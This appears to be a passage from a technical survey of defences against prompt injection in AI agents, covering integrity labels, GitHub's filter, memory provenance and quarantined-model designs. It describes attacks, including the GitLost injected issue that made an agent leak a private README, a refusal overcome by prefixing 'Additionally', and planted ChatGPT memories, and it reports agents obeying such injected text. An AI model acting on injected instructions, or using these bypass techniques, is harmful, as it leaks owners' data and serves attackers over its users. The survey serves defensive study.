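| Blocked | Items by accounts on a block list |

Pull requests from a branch inside a public repository count as approved because only people with write access can create branches there. Everyone else has to work from a separate copy, called a fork.

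The reference documentation from GitHub gives the full calculation. The gateway starts with a base level, which it derives from the author's association with the repository, whether the content has been merged, and whether the repository is private. It then goes down the following list and stops at the first rule that applies. (The labels in the list are GitHub's own, which are short tags that maintainers attach to issues and pull requests.)

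1. If the author is on the block list, the level is blocked.
2. If the item has a refusal label, the level is none.
3. If the author is on the list of trusted users, the level rises to approved, unless it is already higher.
4. If the item has an approval label, the level rises to approved, unless it is already higher.
5. Otherwise the item keeps its base level.

Suppose a public repository has a minimum level of "approved", an approval label called "human-reviewed" and a refusal label called "needs-security-review". Three items would be classified as follows.

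| Item | Base level | Rule that decides | Final level | Does the agent see it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger's bug report that a maintainer has labelled "human-reviewed" | None | 4, approval label | Approved | Yes |
| A contributor's merged pull request that has both labels | Merged | 2, refusal label | None | No |
| A comment by a contractor, classed as a contributor, who is on both the trusted list and the block list | Unapproved | 1, block list | Blocked | No, whatever the minimum |

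The third case can arise when a project has trusted a contractor for months and a security team then finds that somebody has stolen the account. The team can add the account's name to an organisation-wide block list, which GitHub's software merges with each workflow's own list, without editing the trusted lists. In the second case, the refusal label affects only the pull request. The commits it added to the default branch are separate items and keep the label "merged".

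Maintainers can also turn on a feature that treats emoji reactions as reviews. By default, a thumbs-up or heart from someone at the approved level or above promotes an item to approved, and a thumbs-down or confused face demotes it to none.

If the maintainers of a public repository don't set a minimum integrity level, GitHub sets it to "approved". Private and internal repositories have no filter by default. Setting the minimum to "approved" in a private repository would change little because everything there already counts as approved, so only blocks, refusals and disapproving reactions could remove anything. The default is based on restricted access being evidence of integrity, but that evidence is unreliable if, for example, a company's support system copies customers' complaints into a private repository as issues.

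GitHub recommends a minimum of `merged` or `approved` for agents that review or change code, `unapproved` for sorting community reports, and `none` for jobs such as spam detection, where a person should check the agent's output before anyone applies it. Someone who reports a bug but has never contributed code usually has no association with the repository, so their report is labeled `none` and the `unapproved` setting filters it out. An agent that must read every bug report therefore needs a minimum of `none`, which removes only items from blocked accounts.

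The filter also has gaps in its timing. GitHub lets a reporter edit an issue after a maintainer has approved it, and none of the five rules checks whether the text has changed since approval. Some workflows run setup steps before the agent starts, and a second filter covers those steps. It applies only the minimum level and the list of permitted repositories, not the block list, so a setup step could fetch a blocked user's merged pull request and leave the text where the agent will read it.

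The whole scheme depends on maintainers' accounts being secure. *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering*, a post by GitHub's research group, GitHub Next, acknowledges that if an attacker takes over a maintainer's account, the filter will label the attacker's comments as approved.

### The GitLost disclosure

In July 2026 the security company Noma Security published GitLost, an attack on an Agentic Workflow. The attack closely resembles the theft Invariant Labs demonstrated a year earlier. Noma's researchers ran it against their own repositories. According to InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data*, the workflow started whenever somebody assigned an issue. It read the issue's title and body, could read other public and private repositories in the organisation, and could reply with a comment.

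The researchers filed an issue in a public repository that looked like a follow-up note from a vice-president of sales. It asked for a new colour on the login page, then the contents of the public repository's README file (a project's introductory page), and finally the contents of a private repository's README. The agent answered all three requests in a public comment. The private file contained only a few words, but the agent could have published anything its access token allowed it to read.

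Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) reports that the model refused the injected request when it appeared alone but complied when the researchers put the word "Additionally" before it. Expert Insights names GitHub Copilot as the agent. MCP Directory's *GitLost* reproduces the published workflow file, which specifies Claude Opus 4.6.

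The workflow file sets no integrity minimum. The compiled version takes the minimum from a variable that GitHub's software fills in at run time, so the published files don't show which level was in force. Under GitHub's documented default for public repositories, the gateway should remove a stranger's issue from the tool results, while an issue from an account with a formal role in the project would pass. Noma's researchers filed and assigned the issue in their own project, so the demonstration doesn't show whether the filter would have stopped an outsider.

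The filter could not be expected to protect the private README, because everything in a private repository counts as at least approved, which meets the default minimum. Letting the file through is correct as a matter of integrity, since its owner wrote it. Keeping it out of a public comment requires a confidentiality rule. GitHub Next explains that the workflows track secrecy labels but don't yet enforce them, so integrity filtering can't prevent leaks between repositories.

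GitHub also checks what the agent writes. According to GitHub's *Under the hood*, the system holds the agent's proposed changes until the agent has finished, then checks that each change is of a permitted kind, counts them, and strips out secrets such as passwords. A single comment containing ordinary text from a README passes all these checks. MCP Directory points out that the write policy limited which action the agent could take but not the content of that action.

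Several developers objected that this wasn't a vulnerability in GitHub, because the researchers had created a token with access to the private repository and given it to the agent. They have the facts right. GitHub's FAQ states that a workflow can read other repositories only with a personal access token that someone has configured, and the token the agent used was read-only. MCP Directory replies that a demonstration always has to set up the conditions it demonstrates, and that many organisations probably have a broad token in use somewhere. GitLost shows that, once someone supplies a broad token, the system's integrity labels do nothing to keep private text out of public comments. It doesn't show that a workflow with default permissions leaks private code.

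Noma told GitHub about the attack before publishing and proposed a warning in the documentation about sharing keys between repositories. Soon after the disclosure, The Next Web's *GitLost* reported that GitHub hadn't added the warning or responded to questions from The Register, a technology news site. Kiteworks, in *GitHub's AI Agent Leaked Private Code With One Word*, later wrote that GitHub had updated its documentation, but that Noma considers the underlying design flaw unresolved. When MCP Directory published its account, GitHub hadn't released a code fix and the attack wasn't listed in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities.

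### How labels travel from servers to agents

GitHub's gateway labels GitHub data for the company's own product. An agent that also reads mail and chat needs labels from every source, in a format that one client can use. Microsoft puts these labels in a metadata field that MCP already provides on tool calls and results. A client that doesn't support labels can ignore the field and work as before.

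The metadata is a list of paths, each with a label. A path of "$" stands for the whole call or result, and a longer path picks out one part. A label on a part covers everything nested inside it, except anything that has its own label. Labels also pass up to any container that lacks one.

Microsoft's sample Teams call uses two of these paths, one for the whole call (untrusted, public) and one for the message text (trusted, with two permitted readers). A policy can then protect the text as confidential while treating the decision to post as possibly influenced by an attacker. A mail server could use the same format to give each message in a search result its own permitted readers, and to mark the message bodies as untrusted and the arrival times as trusted.

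So far, real servers label data less precisely. Microsoft and GitHub have added optional labels to GitHub's MCP server, which attaches one label to each result. It labels files and issues from a public repository as public and untrusted, and those from a private repository as private and trusted.

These labels partly contradict the integrity filter's. If a maintainer merges a file into a public repository, the filter gives the commit its highest level, but the MCP server labels the file untrusted. They differ because the filter counts the maintainer's review as evidence, while the server checks only whether the repository is public. A client that receives only the label "untrusted" has no information about the evidence behind it, so it can't safely treat the label as equivalent across servers.

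Most servers send no labels. For these, Microsoft has released a gateway that sits between the client and an unmodified server and adds the labels. For each tool, a developer has to describe the structure of the results, write a short function that computes the result's labels from the arguments' labels, and write a policy or choose a ready-made one. That is a fair amount of work for an agent with dozens of tools. Microsoft has covered only selected tools in its own workplace servers.

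It takes less work to infer labels from the annotations that MCP tools can already carry. One annotation indicates whether a tool deals with an "open world" of outside parties. Microsoft suggests labelling the results of open-world tools as untrusted and the results of tools that require a login as private.

The "open world" annotation describes what a tool connects to, but even a closed system may already contain an attacker's text. The MCP specification gives web search as its example of an open-world tool and memory as its example of a closed one, yet the attack on ChatGPT's desktop app used saved memories. A mailbox search has the same problem, because it connects to a single account but strangers can send messages to that account. A developer could reasonably annotate the search as closed, and the program would then have no basis for labeling a hostile email untrusted.

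A server supplies its own annotations and metadata labels, so a malicious one could mark its results as trusted. Before a client relies on either, someone has to decide that the server is honest or put a gateway in front of it.

### One monitor, many labellers

GitHub Next divides the work between guards and a reference monitor. Each guard is software written for one data source. The GitHub guard, for example, has rules for identifying collaborators and commits that have reached the default branch, and it uses them to assign a set of tags. The reference monitor then compares sets of tags without interpreting what any tag means.

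For example, an agent might require the tag "approved:myorg/web-app". The guard puts that tag on a collaborator's comment and leaves it off a stranger's. The monitor checks whether each item has every tag the agent requires, and removes the stranger's comment because one is missing. The tag names the repository because a collaborator on one project may be a stranger to another. When an agent writes an item, the integrity comparison is reversed, so the agent can't give the item a tag that the agent lacks.

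This design makes new sources easier to add. To connect Jira, a system for tracking tasks, a developer writes a Jira guard without changing the monitor. Because the monitor is small and rarely changes, people can examine it thoroughly and might even prove it correct. Mistakes are more likely in the guards, because each has to reflect how people use a particular service. If a guard labels a stranger as a collaborator, the monitor will enforce the wrong label.

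A single generic monitor also requires all the guards to use the same scale. Merging on GitHub is a formal, recorded review, but email has no equivalent. A chat message that ten colleagues have read without objecting has arguably passed some unrecorded review.

### Rules for fields and rules for sources

Labelling the inputs leaves open which of them may decide which parts of an action. Two systems from 2026 answer this differently.

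In *AuthGuard-R*, Chepuri and Srivastava (2026) write a rule for each field. Their system controls robots. In their main example, a hospital worker asks a robot to take medicine to Nurse Station 101. The system turns the request into a structured mission with a fixed destination, object, route and time limit, which the worker confirms and digitally signs. On the way, the robot's camera reads a printed notice that Station 101 is closed and that all packages should go to Station 103.

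Every value that enters the system gets one of eight source labels: operator, supervisor, trusted sensor, camera, audio, retrieved document, memory or model. For each field f, the policy lists the permitted sources, AllowedSrc(f). The list for the destination normally contains only the operator and the supervisor. A trusted sensor may update the robot's current position, and a camera may report that a door is shut, but neither may change the destination. If the language model reads the notice and plans a trip to Station 103, a separate program will reject the plan. If the original station really has closed, the worker can sign a new mission.

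Chepuri and Srivastava ran 240 attacks on two models that planned a robot's actions. Claude Haiku 4.5 followed the false instruction in 23 of 120 trials and Qwen2.5 7B in 86 of 120. AuthGuard-R rejected all 109 resulting actions. It also accepted all seven legitimate actions in a separate set of hand-written cases. The test software was built to assign the correct source labels, and every successful attack changed something the mission had fixed, which makes the perfect score less impressive.

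The researchers intended the robot to return to base only when a trusted reading showed that its battery was low, but at first they left that condition out of the mission. The program accepted an unwanted return to base because the signed mission permitted it. Once they added the condition, the program rejected the same action.

*KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) bases an input's first label on its source. The operator (whoever deploys the agent) writes a short policy that lists the trusted sources, the sensitive data and the recipients who may receive that data. Everything the policy doesn't mention is untrusted and public. Even the user's request is trusted only if the policy lists it as a trusted source.

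Kairos runs the agent inside a virtual machine and monitors the files and network requests that cross the machine's boundary. It can't label a value and track it through the agent, so it has to recognise the value when it comes out.

1. The monitor collects the values in the user's request and in everything the agent reads from a trusted source.
2. When the agent tries to do something, the monitor picks out the values that steer the action, such as a recipient, a web address or a command. The body of an email doesn't steer anything, so it may contain untrusted text.
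3. The monitor looks for each steering value among the trusted ones. Two values match if they are the same apart from capital letters and spaces.
4. It searches the whole action for sensitive data and checks whether the recipient may have it.
5. If both checks succeed, the action goes ahead. If an explicit rule forbids the action, the monitor refuses it. Otherwise the monitor defers it to a separate language model or a person.

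While the monitor waits for a decision, it can hold back many actions and let the agent continue. It applies file changes to a private copy and delays outgoing requests whose answers the agent doesn't need yet. This gives the judge more evidence. For example, if an outside guide has led the agent to install a script that runs whenever the user saves work to a repository, the monitor can see what the script does before deciding whether to keep it.

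In the Project X task, if the user writes out the manager's address, the monitor would find it among the trusted values and allow the summary to be sent. The monitor would defer a message to the attacker's address, which appears only in an untrusted email. If the user writes only "my manager", the agent has to look up the address, and the summary is sent without a second opinion only if the policy lists the company directory as a trusted source.

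Hempel and colleagues tested Kairos on AgentDojo, a suite of simulated office, travel, banking and chat tasks with planted prompt injections. With GPT-4.1 as the agent, attacks succeeded 47.0 per cent of the time without a defence and 2.7 per cent with Kairos. In attack-free runs with Kairos, the agent completed 85.1 per cent of its tasks, about the same as without the defence, and the policy released 83 per cent of actions without querying the second model.

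The researchers then had the monitor refuse everything it would normally defer to the second model. Attacks succeeded about as often as before, but the agent completed only 42.7 per cent of its tasks. So the source rules alone stopped most attacks, but they also blocked much legitimate work that the second model had allowed. In a test where the attacker kept rewriting the injections, 8.8 per cent succeeded, mostly in tasks where the user had told the agent to follow a document's instructions. In those tasks, the second model treated the attacker's instructions in the document as the user's wishes.

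All these tests made the labelling somewhat easier than it would be in practice. The simulated tools gave the monitor named arguments, so the researchers could specify which one held the recipient. At the boundary of a real virtual machine, the monitor receives only file operations and web requests, and must infer from them which values control the action.

Matching values has a further weakness that AuthGuard-R's field rules avoid. Suppose the agent looks up the manager in a trusted directory and receives a list of the whole department, so that every address on the list counts as trusted. If the hostile email contains an instruction to send the summary to Marco, whose address is on the list, the recipient passes the check, and only the rule about sensitive data might stop the message. Kairos can verify that the address is genuine but not that the user chose it. A signed mission that named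 the manager would exclude Marco.

But somebody has to fill in that mission before the work starts. This is practical for a delivery with one destination, but much less so for a request like "reply to whoever reported the fault", where the user doesn't know the recipient yet. Kairos can accept an address that the agent discovers during the job if it comes from a source the operator anticipated and listed.

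## Keeping labels when data is stored or passed between agents

Many agents save notes between conversations or hand work to other agents, and either step can strip a label. Suppose the email assistant reads the hostile message about Project X and sends nothing, but saves a note that summaries should also go to an outside address. A week later, the user asks for another summary in a new conversation. The context label starts at trusted, and the program loads the note along with the user's real preferences, so the attacker's address now looks like the user's own standing instruction.

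Under the tracking rules for a single run, anything a tool writes takes the label of the call that wrote it. These rules can also cover stored data, but only if the store keeps the label and the next run reads it. *Memlineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) describes FIDES as erasing its labels when a run ends.

Tickets and shared documents are also hard to label because the recorded author changes. If an agent reads a stranger's web page and writes its findings into a ticket, the ticket's author is the agent. A program that labels tickets by author will then treat the stranger's claims as the company's own work.

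### What summarising does to a source

Many agents use a model to condense what they read into short notes before storing it, which removes suspicious wording and often the source too. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a web page with an instruction to resume a certain workflow when setting up monitors. The model saves this as "user workflow memory", and in a later run the agent mistakes it for the user's habit.

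The researchers tested agents on pairs of tasks. In the first, the agent read outside content and saved a note, and in the second, it retrieved the note and could take a high-risk action. In one set of scenarios adapted from AgentDojo, attacks succeeded only 8 per cent of the time with notes written by a small Qwen model. Yet 99 per cent of the notes presented outside content as the user's history, an established workflow or something similar. A test that counted only completed attacks would have missed nearly all of this mislabelling.

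A filter for prompt injections made no difference in the main comparison. Asking the model to mention the source in its notes didn't help either. On synthetic cases, attacks succeeded 97 per cent of the time when the notes mentioned the source and 87 per cent when they didn't.

Xu and colleagues therefore keep the source in a separate record that the model can't edit. Each claim in a note gets no more authority than the least trusted source behind it, and a high-risk action needs a recorded confirmation from the user. In tests, no unauthorised action passed this check, and confirmed actions still worked. The set-up made this result almost certain, because the tests supplied correct records. When the researchers forged 10 per cent of the confirmations, about 9 per cent of attacks succeeded. When they deleted 20 per cent of the source records, no attacks succeeded, but only 81 per cent of legitimate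 actions went through.

### The ChatGPT memory case

An attack on ChatGPT's desktop app shows how easily people can overlook this problem. A website planted instructions in the app's saved memories. The security researcher Johann Rehberger had reported to OpenAI in May 2024 that untrusted content could make ChatGPT save false memories, according to his account in Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*. OpenAI closed the report as a model safety issue, not a security issue.

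A month later he combined false memories with a known way to leak data. The macOS app loaded images from outside servers, and an image's address can carry data. OpenAI had added a check on such addresses to its web app in December 2023, but the macOS app still lacked effective protection. A false memory could therefore make the app send every later conversation to an outside server.

In September 2024, OpenAI fixed the confidentiality problem in the macOS app by closing the outgoing channel. The integrity problem remained at that time, because a website could still write to the memories. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that third-party data should never have influenced the memories, which presumably counted as a trusted record of the user's preferences.

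Companies have since adopted the technique for marketing. Over 60 days, Microsoft (2026) found 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies in links in email traffic. Each link opens an assistant with a request already typed in, typically to summarise a page and remember the company as a trusted source. Many of the links are behind buttons labelled "Summarize with AI". Microsoft did not count how many attempts succeeded, and notes that their effect varied between assistants and over time.

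These links also cause text to be mislabeled when labels depend on the channel, because the text arrives as the user's own message. Even a memory system that preserved labels perfectly would then store the text with the wrong label.

### How MemLineage tracks what a memory came from

*Ghost in the Agent* lists memory retrieval as a possible source of attacker-controlled text, along with web search and email. Distrusting everything retrieved from memory would be safe, but without finer labels it would also mark the user's real preferences as untrusted. MemLineage, Ouyang and Hou's system, tries to separate those preferences from attacker-controlled text by recording the ancestry of each memory entry.

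It divides original sources into three classes:

- Trusted sources are the user's prompts and entries that the user explicitly authorised.
- Semi-trusted sources are the results of sandboxed or audited tools. These may really come from the named tool and still contain an attacker's text.
- External sources are web pages, third-party documents and messages from agents on machines that the operator doesn't control.

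Entries that a model derives from other entries are either derived-trusted or derived-untrusted. The stored label is 0 for trusted, 1 for derived-trusted, 2 for derived-untrusted and 3 for external. The semi-trusted class has no number, so whoever deploys the system has to decide which number to give semi-trusted results.

An entry goes through five steps.

1. Record. When the agent saves an entry, the program notes the writer, a fingerprint of the source data, the label and the entry's parents. The parents are the earlier entries that were in the model's context at the time. Each parent gets a weight from 0 to 1 for how much it influenced the new entry.
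2. Sign. The program signs the whole record with the writer's key. Anyone who changes the label later breaks the signature.
3. Log. The program adds the entry's fingerprint to a Merkle log, which combines all the fingerprints into a single value. Anyone who holds that value can check that an entry is in the log and that nobody has altered it. Deleting an entry adds a marker and leaves the old fingerprint in place.
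4. Retrieve. The program checks the signature and the log, drops any entry that fails, and gives the rest to the model with their labels.
5. Check. Before a sensitive tool call, the program looks for untrusted ancestors behind the arguments that matter for security. It can refuse the call, ask the user, retry without the untrusted entry, or replace the bad argument with a value from an authorised source.

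A new entry c inherits the worst label among the parents whose weight is above a threshold τ:

trust(c) = max { trust(p) : w(p, c) > τ }

Ouyang and Hou prove that if a chain starts with an untrusted entry and every link weighs more than τ, the last entry is also untrusted, however many sessions the chain spans. The guarantee depends on how accurate the weights are. The simplest method gives every parent entry a weight of 1, the same cautious assumption label tracking makes within one run. Another has a second model score each parent's influence. A third derives each parent's influence from the internals of an open model, but the researchers haven't tested it yet.

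Raising the threshold τ makes the system less strict, because an entry with no parent above the threshold counts as trusted. If the second model gives the first link a weight of 0.9 and each later link 70 per cent of the one before, the weights are 0.9, 0.63, 0.44, 0.31 and 0.22. The external label then disappears at the fifth rewrite if τ is 0.3, and at the third if τ is 0.5. After that, the note is trusted as much as something the user typed.

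### What the MemLineage tests found

The main tests used scripted attacks and no live model, so each outcome was fixed.

| Defence | Entry from an unregistered writer | Poisoned entry saved under the agent's own key | Summary derived from an untrusted source |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Attack succeeds | Attack succeeds | Attack succeeds |
| Signatures and log only | Blocked | Attack succeeds | Attack succeeds |
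| MemLineage | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |

Signatures fail in the last two columns because the agent did write the entry, and its signature doesn't show what material it used.

Ouyang and Hou also ran a two-session test on live models. The model summarised an outside document into memory, and a later session recalled only the summary. Without a defence, GPT-5.3 Codex made the forbidden call in 5 of 20 trials (25 per cent) and GPT-5.4 mini in 2 of 10 (20 per cent). With MemLineage, neither model's call went through, but the samples are small, so the true rates could be as high as 16 per cent for GPT-5.3 Codex and 28 per cent for GPT-5.4 mini. A third model, GPT-5.2, never attempted the call.

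In six banking cases from AgentDojo, with an agent deliberately set to believe tool output, all six attacks succeeded without the defence and none succeeded with it. The agent finished two of the six user tasks when the defence only refused bad calls, and four when it replaced bad arguments with correct bill details that the test supplied. AgentDojo has no memory between sessions, so these cases tested the final check but not the ancestry tracking. In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found the same gap more widely, with no benchmark in their catalogue covering the complete chain of provenance.

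Writing an entry took about 0.2 milliseconds and checking eight retrieved entries took about 0.7 milliseconds, far less than one call to a model. Checking individual arguments also let more legitimate work through than treating the whole context as untrusted. In 13 scripted tasks that mixed trusted and untrusted material, a context-wide rule allowed none of the sensitive actions, while the argument rule let nine complete and blocked all 13 of the attacker's values.

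The researchers also describe three ways the default settings can fail. The agent may save a note without recording its untrusted parent. An attacker may surround the untrusted text with trusted material so that its weight falls below τ, or the text may be rewritten so many times that the label fades, as in the example above. Stricter settings stopped all three in scripted tests. However, one of them, which refuses any sensitive action based on an entry without parents, also blocked a legitimate instruction that the user had saved directly.

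Giving every parent a weight of 1 seems the better choice for payments and outgoing mail. This will taint some harmless notes, but an attacker can't lower a fixed weight. The protection still depends on the program recording every parent.

### GitHub's separate memory branches

GitHub's Agentic Workflows keep a separate memory for each integrity level instead of estimating influence. GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026), a working draft, describes the memory as a folder of files that persists between runs. The folder is a Git repository with four branches, one for each level of the integrity filter except "blocked".

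| Run's minimum level | Branches it can read | Branch it writes to |
|---|---|---|
| Merged | Merged | Merged |
| Approved | Merged, approved | Approved |
| Unapproved | Merged, approved, unapproved | Unapproved |
| None | All four | None |

Before the agent starts, a script opens the branch for the run's minimum level and copies in the notes from every higher branch. If two versions of a file conflict, the script keeps the one from the higher branch. The agent reads and writes ordinary files and doesn't have to deal with branches. When it finishes, another script saves its changes to the same branch.

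Suppose an agent that sorts bug reports runs with a minimum of "none". A stranger files a report falsely claiming that the maintainers no longer require tests for one folder, and the agent saves this as a note. The note stays on the "none" branch, so an agent that reviews code at the "approved" level never loads it. This protection doesn't depend on a tuned threshold or on a judge that could be fooled. The drawback is that the branch depends on the run's setting rather than on what the agent read, so a useful note drawn entirely from reviewed code will also stay on the "none" branch if the sorting agent wrote it.

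The name of each saved memory includes a short code calculated from the filter's settings. The code is meant to stop a run under a new policy from loading notes saved under an old one. But the draft leaves the list of trusted users blank in that calculation, so adding an account to the list doesn't change the code.

Older memories are a more serious weakness. GitHub expects the first run after an upgrade to find no old memory, but for now the draft keeps a fallback search to help projects migrate. Any old files without branches go onto the "merged" branch, the highest level, and all the other branches start as copies of it. According to the specification, these files have no integrity record, so a note that an attacker planted before the upgrade could end up at every level. Putting old files at the lowest level would be safer.

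### What gets lost between agents

A handoff between agents can lose a label even when no data is stored, because agents often brief each other in prose. *LaunderBench* (Jiao, Liao and Sun, 2026) tests how well twelve models keep track of weak sources. It measures whether a claim that rests on one anonymous guess ends up as an established fact. The test contains no injected instructions, so it provides indirect evidence about security labels.

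In the first test, the models had to say how each person in a chain of up to six steps had learned something. A person could have seen it, heard it from the witness (testimony), or heard it from someone who hadn't seen it (hearsay). Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and o3 made no mistakes. GPT-4o-mini labelled 44 of 60 hearsay reports as testimony. Listing who had told whom reduced the number of times GPT-4.1 made this error from 15 to 1, but raised GPT-4o's number from 0 to 29.

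In the main test, each model read five web pages about an invented claim and answered a question about it. In 100 scenarios, all five pages traced back to the same weak source. Seven models presented the claim as established in 29 to 96 per cent of these scenarios. The other five (GPT-5.5, o3 and three Claude models) did so in at most 5 per cent. Those five also accepted 79 to 100 per cent of 96 matching claims that had independent primary sources, so they weren't simply refusing to commit themselves. When one page carried an editor's note that the figure was unverified, no model's error rate exceeded 4 per cent.

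Some of the good scores depended on how the origin page was worded, and an attacker who writes that page is unlikely to describe its claim as a guess. In another test, every page had the same neutral wording and only the citations showed whether the sources were independent. GPT-5.5, o3 and Claude Opus still treated independent and non-independent sources very differently. Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 68 of 100 weak claims in this test, compared with 2 of 100 in the main test.

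In the handoff test, Jiao and colleagues had four cheaper models answer from a briefing without access to the pages. The figures are out of 100 weak claims.

| Model | Recognised as weak when asked directly | Reported as fact from its own briefing | Reported as fact with its own label attached | Reported as fact with a briefing and label from Claude Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 23 | 96 | 73 | 0 |
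| GPT-4.1-mini | 55 | 76 | 44 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 97 | 76 | 3 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 92 | 78 | 8 | 0 |

GPT-4o could recognise nearly all the weak sources, but its briefings usually left out the warning. Attaching the label as a separate field mostly fixed this problem. With Claude Opus's labels, the four models also accepted all 384 well-supported claims.

A fixed English sentence that the program filled in worked as well as a label in a special format. When Claude Opus wrote the caveat in its own words, the models still rejected every weak claim, but they accepted only 344 of the 384 sound ones. The harm from a wrong label was as large as the benefit from a correct one. When a deliberately poor labeller marked 41 weak scenarios as independent, the four models reported 159 of the 164 resulting claims as fact.

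Each handoff involved a single claim, and nobody tried to deceive the labeller. The receiving models also obeyed the label only because they follow instructions well. For a security label, the program rather than the model should read the field and apply the policy, so that a persuasive briefing can't override it.

### Why a signature does not restore the label

Suppose Priya's research agent reads a stranger's web page and sends Alex's assistant a signed message saying that a supplier's bank details have changed. Despite the signature, the stranger is still one of the message's possible writers, because the web page could have influenced what the agent wrote.

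Existing protocols mostly deal with identity. Version 1.0 of A2A, a protocol for messages between agents, lets an agent's owner sign the card that describes it. *PCM* (2026) points out that under both A2A and MCP, the receiver must rely on the sender to check a statement about what the sender did. A third protocol, ANP, has each request signed, but its specification states that authentication alone doesn't imply business authority.

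Recording who delegated the work doesn't solve the problem either. *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) compares protocols that trace how authority passed from one agent to the next. Such a record could show that Alex's manager authorised the whole chain, even though the stranger's web page shaped the message.

The sender therefore has to pass on the label of what it read, and the receiver needs a reason to believe that label. If the sending model writes the label, an attacker who has influenced the model may influence the label too. Software builders face a similar problem. *PCM* cites the rule in SLSA, a supply-chain security framework, that the build platform should produce the provenance record because the build's own steps may be compromised. By the same rule, the program around the sending model would attach the context label and sign it together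 with the message. The receiving program would then join that label to its own context label.

This is practical when one organisation runs both programs. Between organisations, the receiver has to rely on software it can't inspect, so MemLineage's rule of treating such messages as external is the safer default.

*SafeFlow* (2026) keeps labels on the links between agents inside one system and holds back irreversible actions until it has checked the whole workflow. In one example, the system receives a request to read a configuration file and email a secret from it to an outside address. The secret keeps its label through retrieval and rewriting, and the check blocks the email. The final check uses fixed rules, but a language model assembles the context for each step, so a mistake by that model could still affect the information the rules are applied to.

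## Sending untrusted content to a quarantined model

An agent that reads a stranger's email taints its context, and under the trusted-action policy it can then take no consequential action for the rest of the run. To avoid this, the program can give the email to a second model that has no tools, instead of to the planner. The planner then needs a way to use the email without reading it.

### The Dual LLM pattern

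In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed a design with three parts. The planner, which he calls the privileged model, receives the user's requests and can call tools. The quarantined model reads untrusted text and can only write an answer. The controller, an ordinary program, runs the tools, calls both models and keeps the results in named variables.

If the user asks for a summary of the latest email, the parts work together as follows.

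1. The controller sends the request to the planner.
2. The planner requests the latest email and asks the controller to store it as $VAR1.
3. The controller fetches and stores the email without showing the text to the planner.
4. The planner asks for a summary of $VAR1 from the quarantined model.
5. The controller replaces the name with the email's text, sends the prompt to the quarantined model and stores the answer as $VAR2. It tells the planner that the summary is ready.
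6. The planner writes a reply that contains the name $VAR2, and the controller inserts the summary when it displays the reply.

If the email contains an instruction to delete the whole mailbox, the quarantined model might write a well-formed delete command. That command would only be text in $VAR2, and the controller wouldn't run it because it runs only what the planner requests.

The planner must never read the quarantined model's free text, because a hostile email can make that model repeat the attack in its answer. Willison allows one exception, for answers that the controller can check against a fixed list of categories.

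Willison calls his own proposal "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and one bug that lets untrusted text reach the planner undoes the protection. The quarantined model's output can also still deceive users. A hostile email could make the model add an encoded copy of private text to its answer and ask the user to paste it into a website to get a funny picture.

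### When FIDES hides a result

Hiding every tool result would keep harmless information, such as dates, from the planner. FIDES, the system by Costa and colleagues, hides a result only if showing it would raise the context label. In the notation for labels, the rule for a value v is

hide v if label(v) ⋢ context label

The program applies this test to the whole result first. If the result passes and is a list or a record, the program tests each part the same way, including any nested parts. It stores whatever fails, with its label, in a new variable and gives the planner the variable's name instead.

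For example, a mailbox search might return three emails with trusted arrival times and untrusted subjects and bodies. If the context is trusted, the planner receives the real times, with names such as #read_emails_0.subject in place of the untrusted text. It can identify the most recent email but can't read any subject or body. The context stays trusted, so the agent can still take consequential actions.

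Once the context is untrusted, the program stops hiding untrusted text, because adding more can't raise the context's label any further. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes Prudentia, an agent built on FIDES that works this way. If Prudentia's planner has to read one variable and the user hasn't vouched for its contents, the program opens all the variables.

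The rule covers confidentiality as well as integrity. In a public context, for example, the program would hide a secret payroll file even if all its contents were trusted. In their tests, however, Costa and colleagues hid data only for integrity reasons and relied on policy checks to prevent leaks.

A partly hidden record can mislead the planner. In one AgentDojo task, the user asks the agent to change a bank password if there has been a suspicious transaction. The planner could read the dates and amounts but not the subject of an untrusted transaction. It classified a large payment as suspicious and changed the password without opening the subject. Its context therefore still counted as trusted, and the policy allowed the change.

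Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted only if an attack in the test suite used it, so the amounts counted as trusted. But anyone who sends money to a real account chooses the amount, so an attacker might trigger the password change with one large payment.

To use a hidden value, the planner writes the variable's name as an argument in a tool call. The program looks up the value and its label, puts them into the call, checks the policy and runs the tool. The conversation history keeps only the name, so the planner never reads the completed call.

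Each argument therefore has its own label. In the Project X task, only the email's body is untrusted, so a policy that permits an untrusted body will allow the summary to be sent.

### Three email tasks

Costa and colleagues use three requests to an office assistant to show what variables can and can't do. The letters in the table stand for variables.

| Step | Forward the top three emails in a chat message | Summarise the emails and send the summary | Create a meeting if one of the emails asks for it |
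|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the emails into E | Read the emails into E | Read the emails into E |
| 2 | Send E | The quarantined model summarises E into S | The quarantined model checks E for a meeting request and puts yes or no into A |
| 3 | | Send S | The planner reads A |
| 4 | | | If A is yes, the quarantined model extracts the meeting's details from E into D |
| 5 | | | Create an event from D |

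An agent can forward emails without a quarantined model, because the text moves from one tool to another unchanged, but it needs one to summarize them, because a model has to read the text. The planner can still plan the steps without knowing what the summary contains. An attacker could make the summary false or empty. A stricter policy that allows only trusted arguments would prevent this, but it would also block accurate summaries.

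The meeting task differs because the planner can't determine whether to create an event without information from the emails. It needs only one bit, the yes or no in A. That bit is technically untrusted data in the planner's context, but Costa and colleagues suggest a policy that allows it because a bare yes or no is unlikely to carry an injected instruction.

The attacker can still get a meeting into the calendar by asking for one in the email, which also supplies the date and the list of participants. If the calendar sends invitations automatically, the attacker decides who gets them, so the policy needs a rule for participants as well.

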